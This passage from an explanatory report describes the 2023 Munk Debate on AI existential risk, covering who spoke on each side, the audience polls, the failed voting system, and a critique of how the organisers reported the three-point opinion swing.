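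The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June did poll its audience beforehand. Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33 per cent opposed it. When asked, 92 per cent said they might change their minds.

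LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about the technology. According to von Wendt, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it docile and under control, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time and called the danger science fiction. Von Wendt, who describes himself as heavily biased towards the other side, suspected their disagreement helped them by making LeCun look moderate.

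The voting system failed in the hall during the closing vote, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards, and it is not clear how many did. The video showed a final result of 61 to 39 per cent in favour of the motion, which the organisers later corrected to 64 to 36. Munk Debates judges a debate by the change in opinion, so it declared the opponents the winners on a three-point swing, although nearly two-thirds of voters still supported the motion.

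Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the three-point swing is a net change. If 10 per cent had moved against the motion and 7 per cent towards it, the swing would have been the same, but 17 per cent would have changed their minds. Even if nobody changed their mind, the whole swing could have come from some people not answering the email.
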